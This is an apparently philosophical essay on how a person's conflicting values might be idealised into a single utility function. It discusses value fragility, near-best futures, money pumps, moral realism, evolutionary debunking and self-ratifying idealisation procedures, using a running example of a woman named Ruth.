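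Armstrong's post *On the fragility of values* helps to separate two kinds of small error. Suppose a good utility function, *U*, equals the lowest of its hundred components, which include friendship, love and autonomy. If we forget autonomy, the maximiser has no reason to provide any, and *U* will probably be 0. But suppose we include all hundred components and add an irrelevant term, *W*, that ranges from 0 to 1. A maximiser of *U* + *W* will never give up more than one unit of *U*, because *W* could not make up for the loss. If one unit is small compared with what is at stake, this error is harmless.

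So a tiny error can have an enormous effect on the scores. This is a problem for the rule "change as little as possible", which limits changes to Ruth's attitudes but doesn't account for what a maximiser would do with the result. A small mistake in weighing can even have the same effect as an omission. When Ruth maximised *x* + 0.9*y*, she got no more adventure than if the function had ignored it.

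Maximising a function may still produce some of what it omits. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that people today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Armstrong answered that this is unusual, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules.

Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI alignment, gives a better reason for doubt. She thinks human values are probably partly redundant, like the neurons in a trained neural network, which still works well after losing some of them. She also thinks boredom is a poor example, because avoiding repetition serves other values. If a renormalisation left out Ruth's dislike of repetition but kept her curiosity and her love of company, it might still recommend a varied life. But this reply works only where values overlap. If a renormalisation left out consciousness, it is hard to see what could replace it.

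### Other people and later selves

Yudkowsky was writing about non-human minds, but Carlsmith asks why his argument shouldn't apply to humans too, since it puts no limit on how small a difference in values can be ruinous. Some of Carlsmith's friends wouldn't mind repeating the best experience for ever, or living in a simulation with no contact with reality. If they still feel that way after reflection, their ideal world would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky, as a world full of paperclips would be.

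Similar moral theories can have very different ideals too. Negative utilitarians, unlike classical ones, care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and belong to the same circles, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative ones would empty it. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends.

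The argument also applies to oneself. Ruth's values might change slightly if she read a book, fell in love or had indigestion. If every small difference is ruinous, she can trust only her present self with the future, not the person she will be tomorrow. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with complete power. One of his readers similarly objected that if adding people with different values to the world were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, which seems wrong.

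The reader's comparison is imperfect, because people in a growing population have to share power and trade with each other. But an argument against even tomorrow's Ruth probably contains a mistake, most likely that it treats all small differences alike. Losing a little of her taste for travel probably wouldn't matter much, but ceasing to care whether anyone is conscious could matter enormously. Two renormalisations of Ruth can differ in either way, so the ideal world under one may be unacceptable under the other, even though both are hers.

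### Extending familiar concepts

Renormalisations can also diverge because they extend a person's concepts differently. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes what happens when the features we built our goals on stop occurring together. Suppose a program learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It could classify the pictures by the faces or by the words, and both rules work until it is shown a smiling face with "sad" printed on it.

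Sometimes there is only one sensible way to extend a concept, as when we count a car in a new colour as a car. Sometimes there are several, as with the everyday idea of temperature, which led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot and cold feel. Ruth's idea of a good life comes from people who live for about eighty years and usually enjoy getting what they want, so it doesn't determine how she should value a life of a thousand years, or a mind that feels constant bliss and achieves nothing.

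Armstrong doesn't believe there is a true human utility function that the right extension would uncover. He also accepts that whether someone has extended a concept *well* is a value judgement, which we also have to extend to new cases. But he thinks people have often extended concepts well. For example, they started with the statement that all men are created equal and eventually concluded from it that women should vote, which its writers had not intended. This extension succeeded, although we judge it a success partly because we hold the values it produced.

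Armstrong thinks we may not need a unique extension, because we can often mix several. Most people have no settled view on how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers they might give lead to a world with both art and people. Likewise, he thinks a vast number of trade-offs between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds. One way to mix values is to add the logarithms of their scores, so that the total drops sharply if any score approaches zero. With Ruth's two goods, an even split maximises this sum, just as it maximises the product.

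Mixing fails when values are directly opposed. We can easily satisfy both someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants people to flourish, but not if the first person wants people to suffer instead. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a stranger difficulty. He wants a high bank balance, but we could extend this wish so that he wants a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour or attitudes showed some sign of them. This is sensible, but it requires a normative assumption about which changes in the world are relevant to what someone wants.

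### How many futures are nearly as good as the best?

Armstrong's optimism depends on how good a world has to be to count as good enough. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many futures would come close to the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5, so a mostly great future is at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

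They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little suffering. This world could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. It might be far smaller than it could have been, or treat conscious computer programs as property. Its people might have pleasure but lack the achievement that matters, or spend resources on achievement when only pleasure matters.

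To show how a single flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7 per cent of that threshold. If we average the factors instead, a future of the same rank scores about two thirds of the new one-in-a-thousand threshold. As with friendship and adventure, the result depends mainly on whether the goods can replace each other.

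If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future must also use most of the resources available. An ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. Whether people would agree on that range and aim for it is a separate question.

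A future can fall far short of the best without being bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the common-sense utopia would be wonderful, even if it were only a minute fraction as good as the best future. On a view where value grows in proportion to resources, we should give up that utopia for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Many people would rather reject the view. Their argument suggests that most renormalisations are bad to maximise if "bad" means far short of the best, but it gives much less support to that claim if "bad" means worse than an ordinary decent world.

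### Would diminishing returns help?

Small errors do less harm if each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. Suppose Ruth maximises √*x* + 0.9√*y*, which undervalues adventure by the same 10 per cent as before. She now chooses about 55 units of friendship and 45 of adventure. This scores about 0.1 per cent lower than an even split on the unweighted sum of square roots, and about 1 per cent lower on the product.

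Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, thinks this explains why people fear extreme results. He imagines a robot that can collect one kind of reward on the left or another on the right, but isn't sure which it is meant to collect. It should stay on the side more likely to have the right reward if returns are constant, but keep returning to both sides if they diminish even slightly. According to Armstrong, we would have nothing to fear from the robot staying on one side if our values were really linear and we had dealt with other errors, such as omissions. We fear it because we know that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun isn't as good as one with both.

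A commenter replied that it might be hard to find out how quickly returns diminish, and that if we averaged over many guesses, the guesses with the slowest decline would probably dominate. Armstrong suggested normalising the functions first, but this brings back the dispute over how to normalise. Diminishing returns also don't help with omissions, since someone who maximises √*x* alone still puts everything into friendship.

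Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that diminishing returns needn't make near-best futures common either. Suppose there is a limit to how much value humanity can add, and we score good and bad things separately. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could come very close to the limit for good things. But if even a tiny proportion of it were bad, the total harm would be huge and could cancel most of the gain.

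We could instead subtract the bad things from the good before applying the limit. More futures would then count as mostly great, but some results would be strange. A future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things would be worth no more than extinction. If we added one small utopia around a single star, that future would count as mostly great.

These are good reasons to doubt that diminishing returns make it easy to get close to the best, but they don't undermine the more modest point about Ruth's two goods. If several renormalisations keep all her main values and give each of them diminishing returns, moderate differences in weight may do little harm.

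### Bad by whose standard?

We need some other standard to call any renormalisation's result bad, as we did with the genie that maximised pleasure. The most obvious one is Ruth's present values.

Suppose one renormalisation of Ruth's values implies that only pleasant experience matters. Maximising it produces a universe of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no real independence and never grow. Ruth would probably be appalled, because by her present values this result is bad and the common-sense utopia would be much better. Yudkowsky uses roughly this standard in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that improving human values requires a criterion for what counts as better, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. It includes people's views about how their values should change, so judging by it needn't mean keeping everything as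 it is.

But the renormalisation was supposed to repair Ruth's present values, which conflict and give little guidance about worlds unlike her own. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims could not easily see that these were wrong. If people had rejected every moral change that appalled them, many of those practices would have survived. Ruth's horror is therefore a reason to check the procedure, but if she could reject any result she disliked, there would be little point in idealising her values.

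If we judge the result by other renormalisations, the answer depends on which one we use. Under one that counts only pleasure, the happiness machines are ideal and the common-sense utopia is a waste of resources. Under one that multiplies pleasure by friendship, the machines score 0. Counting how many renormalisations favour each side doesn't help, because the totals depend on how finely we distinguish one renormalisation from another.

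If there is an independent moral truth, Ruth's present values and all her renormalisations could be wrong. The happiness machines might be the best outcome even though she hates the idea, or the machines and the common-sense utopia might both be terrible for a reason nobody has thought of. Her horror would count against the machines only if her reactions were a reliable guide to that truth.

If a renormalisation kept Ruth's envy and dropped her affection for other people, maximising it would mean making as many people as possible fail. That would be bad by her present values, by nearly all her other renormalisations and by any moral truth we can take seriously. But few people would defend the procedure that produced such a renormalisation. The premise that some renormalisations are bad to maximise matters more, and is more disputed, when it concerns procedures that thoughtful people do defend,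 such as the one that led to the happiness machines.

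## Can a standard outside the person make the choice?

When Ruth recoils from a universe of happiness machines, she relies on the values we are trying to repair. A criterion that didn't depend on her preferences would avoid this circularity. The most natural candidate is accuracy, because we judge most other procedures by it.

Suppose we change the battery in Ruth's watch before using it to check the time. This makes sense because there is a correct time, and a watch with a fresh battery is more likely to show it. If the time were simply whatever Ruth's watch showed, reliability would be no reason to change the battery. In his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch uses this example against people who think that idealised wants make things valuable. They can't defend idealisation as a more reliable guide to value, because on their view there is no independent value for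 it to match.

Enoch argues that people who think desires create value face a dilemma. It seems natural for them to count the desires people actually have, but misinformed people want things that do them no good. Idealised desires give more believable results, but they still have to explain why those desires are the ones that count. Enoch doesn't think it is enough to point to the results, because we could in principle invent many theories that fit them equally well.

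The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that we already trust our desires more when we have imagined an option fully. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value and that a clear view helps us find it. But he allows that a defender can admit that ordinary talk about value rests on this assumption, and offer idealised desires as a replacement for it. Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch has conceded a good deal.

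### What accuracy can justify

Sobel's main reply is that idealised desires can be accurate about the options. Suppose Ruth wants to marry her school sweetheart and doesn't know how badly they would get on. Even if there is no independent fact about whether the marriage would be good for her, there is a fact about what it would be like. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines. We give her information so that she can form a desire about the real one, just as we cleanse an ice-cream taster's palate without first deciding which flavour the taster ought to like.

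This did not satisfy Enoch, who answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but it seems right as far as it goes. It gives us a reason to correct false beliefs without assuming any independent truth about value. Informed desires also don't have to seem foreign to the person. Sobel points out that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be very odd to refuse their advice because it might give one alien desires.

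However, correcting a person's beliefs about means is easier to justify than revising her ends. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants gin and doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol. We can correct him without changing what he ultimately wants. The philosopher Donald Hubin therefore proposes that we count only what people actually want for its own sake, together with whatever would really satisfy those desires. Enoch asks why those desires should count and not the rest. In the petrol case there is a good answer, since the man wants the contents of the bottle only if they are gin.

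Most renormalisations have to do more than this. Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken, and thinks that only one of them, Alfred, is straightforwardly wrong about the means. Alfred takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, unaware that it is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Denny, by contrast, is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the same money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away.

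Sobel could say that Denny doesn't have the donation accurately in mind until he has pictured it. But Denny could also picture thirty years of evenings at the piano, and it isn't clear how he should divide his attention between the two. The piano gets half if he spends equal time on each option, but much less if he spends equal time on each person whose life would change. Neither division involves a false belief, yet they could lead him to different choices. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have failed to see how different its roles can be. Alfred and Denny illustrate this, since Alfred needs a fact and Denny needs a way to weigh the facts he has.

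Many theories also require the idealised person to be calm, empathetic or free from bias. If being calm helps Ruth see what the flats are like, the requirement for accuracy already covers it. If it doesn't, we need another reason to consult her when she is calm.

Carlsmith considers a different justification for full information. Once Ruth knows everything, she can't put off a decision in the hope of learning something new. This may be a good reason to learn first and decide afterwards, though it is less clear why it should apply to someone who would rather not know the truth. But it doesn't help her decide. Requiring accurate beliefs rules out any procedure that would leave Alfred with his robot or the drinker with his petrol, but it doesn't rule out any of the three repairs of Ruth's circle, because she already knows the rent, light and commute of each flat.

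### Does coherence have authority of its own?

If Ruth's circular preferences cost her money, perhaps she has a reason to become coherent whatever else she wants. Suppose she lives in a flat over the bakery and has £1,000. She prefers the canal flat to the bakery flat, the station flat to the canal flat, and the bakery flat to the station flat. On each of three days, her landlord will offer to move her to the flat she prefers to her current one, for £10. The offers form what philosophers call a money pump, because if she accepts all three, she ends up back over the bakery with £970.

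Ruth can see the whole plan in advance and still pay £30 to stay where she is. She will accept on the third day, since she always prefers the next flat round the circle and there are no later offers to consider. On the second day, she knows that accepting will leave her one flat further round than refusing would, so she accepts then too. On the first day, she can work out that accepting every offer will leave her over the bakery, while refusing only the first will leave her near the station. She prefers the bakery by more than £10, so she accepts.

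This looks like a clear failure, since Ruth would rather have the bakery flat and £1,000 than the same flat and £970. Katja Grace asks why that preference should settle the matter. Including the money, Ruth has four preferences:

- the canal flat and £990 over the bakery flat and £1,000
- the station flat and £980 over the canal flat and £990
- the bakery flat and £970 over the station flat and £980
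- the bakery flat and £1,000 over the bakery flat and £970

These four preferences form a circle too. The money-pump argument uses the fourth to show that something is wrong with the other three. But Ruth could just as well conclude that she shouldn't mind the loss, because she paid for three improvements and got them. To choose between these conclusions, we have to decide which of her preferences deserve more trust.

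In a more radical example from Grace, someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person will swap $1 for an apple, the apple for $2, the $2 for two apples, and the two apples for $4, and consider each swap fair. By repeating these swaps she can reach any amount, so she seems indifferent between having $1 and having a fortune. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so her valuation of bread is inconsistent too. Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. If every outcome is as good as every other, the person has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

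Grace isn't sure that incoherence must always lead to indifference between everything, and she notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to see themselves that way. Her impression is that people become more coherent with time. In her argument, every indifference is equally firm, but most people would rather give up one of their prices for an apple than stop caring about money.

So one could reply on Ruth's behalf that money helps her get almost everything else she wants. Ceasing to mind its loss would therefore conflict with many of her preferences, while changing her mind about two flats would conflict with very few. I think this explains why most people who notice a money pump want to escape it. But the reply appeals to what Ruth cares about, and someone who loved moving house might think three moves were well worth £30.

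Even if coherence did have independent authority, we could not use it to choose between renormalisations. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of strict preference. Only 3,628,800 of them order the options from best to worst, so requiring coherence eliminates all but about one pattern in ten million. But a renormalisation by definition produces a coherent utility function, so this requirement rules out none of the results we have to choose between. Any of the three repairs to Ruth's circle would stop the landlord, since each gives Ruth a favourite flat that she won't pay to leave.

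We can't even use coherence to choose between a utility function and its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of every number in a coherent function, we reverse every preference, but the new function is also coherent. An agent who maximised suffering could meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as easily as one who minimised it.

### Simple principles or faithful ones?

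Scientists also have to choose among consistent theories, and they often prefer simpler ones. People face similar choices in ethics. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks he may buy such a suit instead of using the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Giving up any one of these three beliefs would make the other two consistent. If he wants a simple theory, he will probably give up the belief that he may buy the suit, and donate the money. If he wants to keep his reactions to particular cases, he will give up the belief that the cases are morally alike, and look for a difference.

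Aiming for a reflective equilibrium doesn't tell him which to choose. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, describes how people come to see their earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarians, who start from much the same intuitions as other people but end up caring primarily about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

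In science, simplicity competes with fit to the data. For values, Ngo thinks it competes with "conservatism", his term for keeping the values and goals one already has. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, so they accept conclusions that most people reject. He adds that people systematise their moral views much more readily than their tastes in food. The opposite process also occurs, as when someone who cares about friendship in general gradually comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

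We can see how much the balance matters by putting a price on complexity. Suppose Ruth has ten firm intuitions about moral cases and is considering three theories. Each theory scores one point for every intuition it preserves, and loses a fixed penalty for every principle it contains:

| Theory | Principles | Intuitions preserved | Score with penalty 0.1 | Score with penalty 0.5 | Score with penalty 1.5 |
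|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise happiness | 1 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Three general duties | 3 | 8 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| A separate rule for each case | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

Ruth should adopt the separate rules if the penalty is below about 0.29, the three duties if it is between that and 1, and the single principle if it is above 1. Whatever the penalty, she can reject a theory that has five principles and preserves only seven intuitions, because the three duties preserve more intuitions with fewer principles. But this kind of comparison doesn't eliminate any of the three theories in the table. And if simplicity were all that mattered, she should value nothing, because hardly any utility function is simpler than one that gives every outcome the same number.

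Scientists can test a theory on new data to find out how heavily to penalise complexity. A theory with too many parts fits the random errors in the old data and then predicts the new data badly. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we judge values by the standards of physics, mathematics and statistics, where we can check our answers. But simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth there is often simple. That would give us no reason to want simple values if there is no truth about value to find.

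We could also run a version of the scientific test on Ruth herself, building theories from some of her intuitions and seeing which best predicted the rest. This would set the penalty without relying on anybody's taste for simplicity, and it makes sense if her intuitions are her values plus random noise. But her errors may not be random, and a theory would also score well for predicting her prejudices, or her tendency to judge a case differently depending on what she had just read. To discount those, we would again need a normative assumption about which of her intuitions are mistakes.

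Simplicity is also hard to measure because, according to Ngo, a value is simple relative to the concepts someone already uses to understand the world. "Do what God wants" is a short instruction to a believer, but an atheist would need a whole theology to make sense of it. As with the complexity of planners and rewards, the ranking depends on the language, and here it isn't obvious which languages are reasonable. Ruth can name happiness in one word, but a neuroscientist might need a book to say which brain states it covers.

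### Insight or brainwashing?

Perhaps we should accept only procedures that change people's values in legitimate ways. Most people would accept a change that came from a good argument and reject one that came from a blow to the head, but it is harder to say what makes a change legitimate.

Besides the novel described earlier, which would turn him into an egoist without telling him anything false, Carlsmith imagines machines that induce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to think that being in the machine is the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. But travel, good food and romantic love also work through reward signals, and we don't usually call someone who has learned to love Italy an addict. So a person leaving the machine may have learned how good the experience is or become dependent on it.

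One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked for any claim. Suppose an orator called Bob can convince Ruth of anything. If he convinces her that only pleasure matters, she learns something about Bob but nothing about pleasure. The test rules out Bob, as well as drugs or patterns of pixels that could implant any belief equally well. Without this restriction, any utility function could count as somebody's idealised values.

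Still, the test produces both false passes and false failures. If the novel could only ever produce egoists, it would pass because its power depends on its content, but that would not reassure an altruist. Ruth's love for her home town fails, because she would have loved another town just as much if she had grown up there. Much of what people feel for their families fails for the same reason. Few people would accept a renormalisation that removed these attachments on the grounds that they could have had different objects.

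It isn't even clear how to apply the test to the bliss machine. If the same reward signal came with counting tiles, visitors might decide that counting tiles was the highest good. That suggests the signal produces their conviction, whatever it is paired with. But if we rejected the conviction for that reason, we would have to reject romantic love too.

The test loses much of its justification if there is no independent truth about value. We distrust Bob on arithmetic because he could persuade people of false sums as easily as true ones. If there is no moral truth for Ruth's values to match, we can't object to Bob on these grounds, and Enoch's problem returns.

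Another approach is to accept only changes that bring out values the person already has. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) calls this the unfolding of latent values and argues that it can't explain most real cases of value change. A child who hates violence could grow up to be a pacifist, or could decide that peace depends on a state with a monopoly of force. Both views could grow out of the same early attitude, so nothing in the child determines which one was latent.

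Ammann also describes Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not saying false things. She now thinks it also rules out deceiving people with true statements. She could instead have refined the idea by asking whether white lies are acceptable, whether one must be honest willingly or only out of duty, or how much trouble one must take to avoid misleading others. If each of these three questions has two possible answers, independent of the others, Clara could reach any of eight versions of honesty, all of them reasonable extensions of her original idea.

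We also can't solve the problem by forbidding all change. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and don't begin life with a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet situations they have no attitude about. They can acquire one only by changing their values. Ruth is in this position with her two worlds. A procedure that could only bring out what was already in her would probably have to leave the comparison between them open, but a utility function can't leave it open.

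A criterion of legitimacy therefore has to sort changes that could have gone differently. Ammann claims that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. One promising example of a legitimate change, which she takes from the philosopher Agnes Callard, is someone who sets out to appreciate fine cooking before they can enjoy it. They vaguely sense something good there and try to understand it better. This seems quite different from what happens to an altruist who picks up the wrong novel.

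The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first person wanted to change and the altruist didn't. This explanation makes legitimacy depend on the person's own attitudes, and it would exclude some changes that most of us accept. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that experiences such as becoming a parent can transform what someone cares about in ways that are hard or impossible to anticipate. Many parents endorse the values they end up with, even though they never set out to acquire them.

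### If there are moral truths

Moral realism here means the view that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If it is true, Enoch's problem disappears, because the best procedure is the one most likely to find those truths. We should then give simplicity whatever weight makes moral theories most accurate. Whether the egoist novel enlightens or misleads its readers depends on whether egoism is true. If the order in which Ruth reads two books would change her conclusions, the better order is the one that leads her to the truth.

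This would solve the problem in principle, provided the moral truth is complete. If there is no fact about which of Ruth's two worlds is better, or about exactly how much better one outcome is than another, several utility functions will be consistent with all the moral truths. The solution also changes the project somewhat. If the happiness machines really are best, a perfect procedure would lead to them from anyone's values, and we might wonder why we needed to start with Ruth's. A realist can reply that the truth may give people's own preferences an important place. For example, it might be an objective fact that Ruth should live in whichever flat she would like best.

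Many philosophers doubt that such truths exist. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, objects to the idea that reasons for action are necessary and independent of minds, as mathematical truths seem to be. Reasons have weights, and we use them to settle practical problems. Jurjako finds it puzzling that facts independent of us should fit our problems so neatly. His critic Yifan Sun answers that an unchanging principle can apply to changing circumstances. For example, Sun has a reason to phone his mother when she expects the call but not when she is napping. Jurjako asks what makes this a reason for Sun in particular, and thinks the natural answer is that Sun cares about his mother. If she had always treated him badly, he might have no such reason.

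I don't find this decisive. A realist could say that there is a necessary truth about how much caring matters, as the truths of arithmetic apply to however many apples we have. But Jurjako is right that the realist then has to explain why caring has this importance, or say that it simply does. On his own view, something is a reason for a person if she would be disposed to act on it when rational, and he doesn't assume that rational people would all reach the same conclusions. If he is right, we can't settle the choice by appealing to an independent truth.

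Even if there are moral truths, we might have no way to recognise them. Evolutionary debunking arguments try to show that natural selection has shaped our values in a way that undermines our reasons for trusting them. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. Sharon Street argues that evolution has affected our values in a similar way. She sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

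This argument threatens our choice of a standard as well as Ruth's opinions about particular cases. We can't avoid it by leaving the details open and telling her to adopt whatever values the true moral theory recommends. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this criterion, or any other, is itself a normative judgement. If evolution has made all such judgements unreliable, we can't trust this one either.

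This argument may be too general, because evolution also shaped our eyesight and our ability to reason, and we still trust those. A defender can reply that seeing a cliff where it really is helps an animal survive, but it is hard to say how seeing a moral truth would help. Dale and Saad themselves call debunking arguments extremely controversial, and note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a very large part of what we believe.

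Narrower debunking arguments could be more helpful, because they give us a reason to trust some values over others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence, and François Jaquet makes a similar case against favouring our own species. If these arguments are right, we should prefer a renormalisation that discounts Ruth's partiality towards herself and other humans. That standard would come from outside Ruth and have some empirical support.

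It is hard to know where to stop applying this argument, because evolution presumably also shaped Ruth's love for her family and her dislike of pain. Dale and Saad warn that an artificial intelligence that had learned to distrust tribal attitudes might then reject good beliefs about the importance of friends and family. To prevent this, we would have to say which evolved attitudes are errors, and that is largely what we wanted to learn from the argument.

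Street avoids the problem by giving up independent moral truths. On her view, the moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's attitudes. Evolution can't have led us away from facts that our attitudes create, any more than it could have misled everybody about etiquette. But this view needs a procedure, so we still have to choose one. Dale and Saad add that whether morality works this way may not depend on our attitudes, in which case evolution could have misled us about that too.

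Realists also disagree about how to look for moral truths. Some trust abstract principles most, partly because evolution seems less likely to have produced them directly. Others trust judgements about particular cases, since we can be more certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than that any general theory is correct. These methods are hard to test, because we can compare their results only with moral claims we already accept, and the methods differ over which of those claims we should keep.

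Suppose one method implies that the happiness machines are the best possible outcome, and another implies that the common-sense utopia is better. Critics of the first method will call its conclusion absurd, and its defenders will reply that this reaction is the sort of evolved prejudice the method corrects. We can still reject a method that implies slavery is acceptable, because both sides accept that test. But the two methods may give the same answer in every case that everyone accepts as a test, and differ only on the machines.

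A realist can still insist that one of the methods is correct. Dale and Saad describe a view on which what we should do doesn't depend on our beliefs or evidence, so the right values are right even if nobody could reasonably be confident in them. On this view a correct answer exists in principle, but someone who has to choose between the two methods can't use it.

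## Can a person's own attitudes make the choice?

Ruth has views about how people should form and revise their values. She wishes she didn't envy her brother, she trusts her judgement more after a night's sleep, and she dislikes rules with too many exceptions. Perhaps we should renormalise her values in the way she approves of now, or in the way she would approve of if her views had improved.

### The procedure she endorses now

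Ruth's envy seems an easy case. She wants her brother's restaurant to fail and wishes she didn't, so we could delete the desire she disowns. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such higher-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is about which desires to have. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. A therapist who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to give in to it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

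Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He identifies with the second desire because it is the one he wants to act on, and the craving seems to him like a force that isn't his own. Another addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on, and Frankfurt calls him a wanton. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his account suggests that renormalisation should keep the desires a person identifies with and drop those she would rather not act on.

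Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire about desires should have any special authority. Ruth's wish to be free of envy is only another desire, so adding it to her conflict doesn't explain why it should win. A third-order desire in its favour would need the same explanation. Frankfurt had tried to prevent this regress by saying that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson found this arbitrary, because it doesn't explain where the commitment gets its authority.

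Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, yet see nothing good in doing so. We can ignore her urge because it doesn't express a judgement about what is worth doing, and the same may be true of Ruth's envy. But the distinction doesn't help with Ruth's circular preferences among three flats, because each preference expresses a judgement about which flat is better.

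A person can also condemn the better of two attitudes they hold. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, believes that this is wrong, and despises himself for being too weak to hand Jim over. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. Frankfurt's rule might well remove Huck's sympathy, and Watson's distinction doesn't obviously protect it, because Huck sincerely judges that he ought to turn Jim in.

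Carlsmith adds that people are torn about procedures as well as about what they want. Ruth likes simple principles on some days and trusts her reactions to particular cases on others. Settling this conflict requires a procedure, but the conflict is about which procedure to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

Even if Ruth had one firm view, we might not want it to be final. Suppose she endorses a kind of reflection in which simple principles override particular reactions, then learns that it would make her care no more about her sister than about a stranger. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the procedure. But if her present endorsement makes the procedure correct, she can't have been wrong to endorse it. Carlsmith also points out that some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs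 early and stopped them from learning more. If we reject their choice because they would choose differently if better informed, we are no longer relying on their present views.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

To ask which procedure an idealised Ruth would choose, we first need a procedure for idealising her. We could accept this circularity and look for self-ratifying procedures, meaning those that rank first according to the values they produce. Self-ratification seems a reasonable minimum requirement, because if a kind of reflection led Ruth to values by which it was a mistake, we would have good reason to distrust it.

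However, brainwashing can pass this test. Suppose a scientist rewires Ruth so that she cares only about the number of paperclips, and we then ask her which procedure we should have used. Acting on her new values would produce more paperclips than acting on the values any other procedure would have given her, so she ranks brainwashing first.

The same argument works for almost any procedure. Let *o*(*u*) be the best feasible outcome according to the utility function *u*. If procedure *R* gives Ruth the function *u*<sub>R</sub>, then using *R* and acting on the result leads to *o*(*u*<sub>R</sub>). Using another procedure, *S*, leads to *o*(*u*<sub>S</sub>). By definition, no feasible outcome scores higher on *u*<sub>R</sub> than *o*(*u*<sub>R</sub>) does, so *u*<sub>R</sub> ranks *R* at least as high as *S*. With three procedures and some invented scores, the highest number in each row is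 always the procedure's own:

| Values used to judge | Outcome of brainwashing | Outcome of a pleasure-only procedure | Outcome of a procedure that keeps all Ruth's main values |
|---|---|---|---|
| From brainwashing | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| From the pleasure-only procedure | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| From the procedure that keeps her main values | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The argument assumes that Ruth's values concern only outcomes, not how she came to hold them. If the scientist also left her with a strong hatred of brainwashing, she might reject the procedure that produced her values. So the test excludes some procedures, but a careful brainwasher could remove that hatred, or make Ruth believe that he had helped her see the truth. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to achieve and has little to do with what the person cared about at the start.

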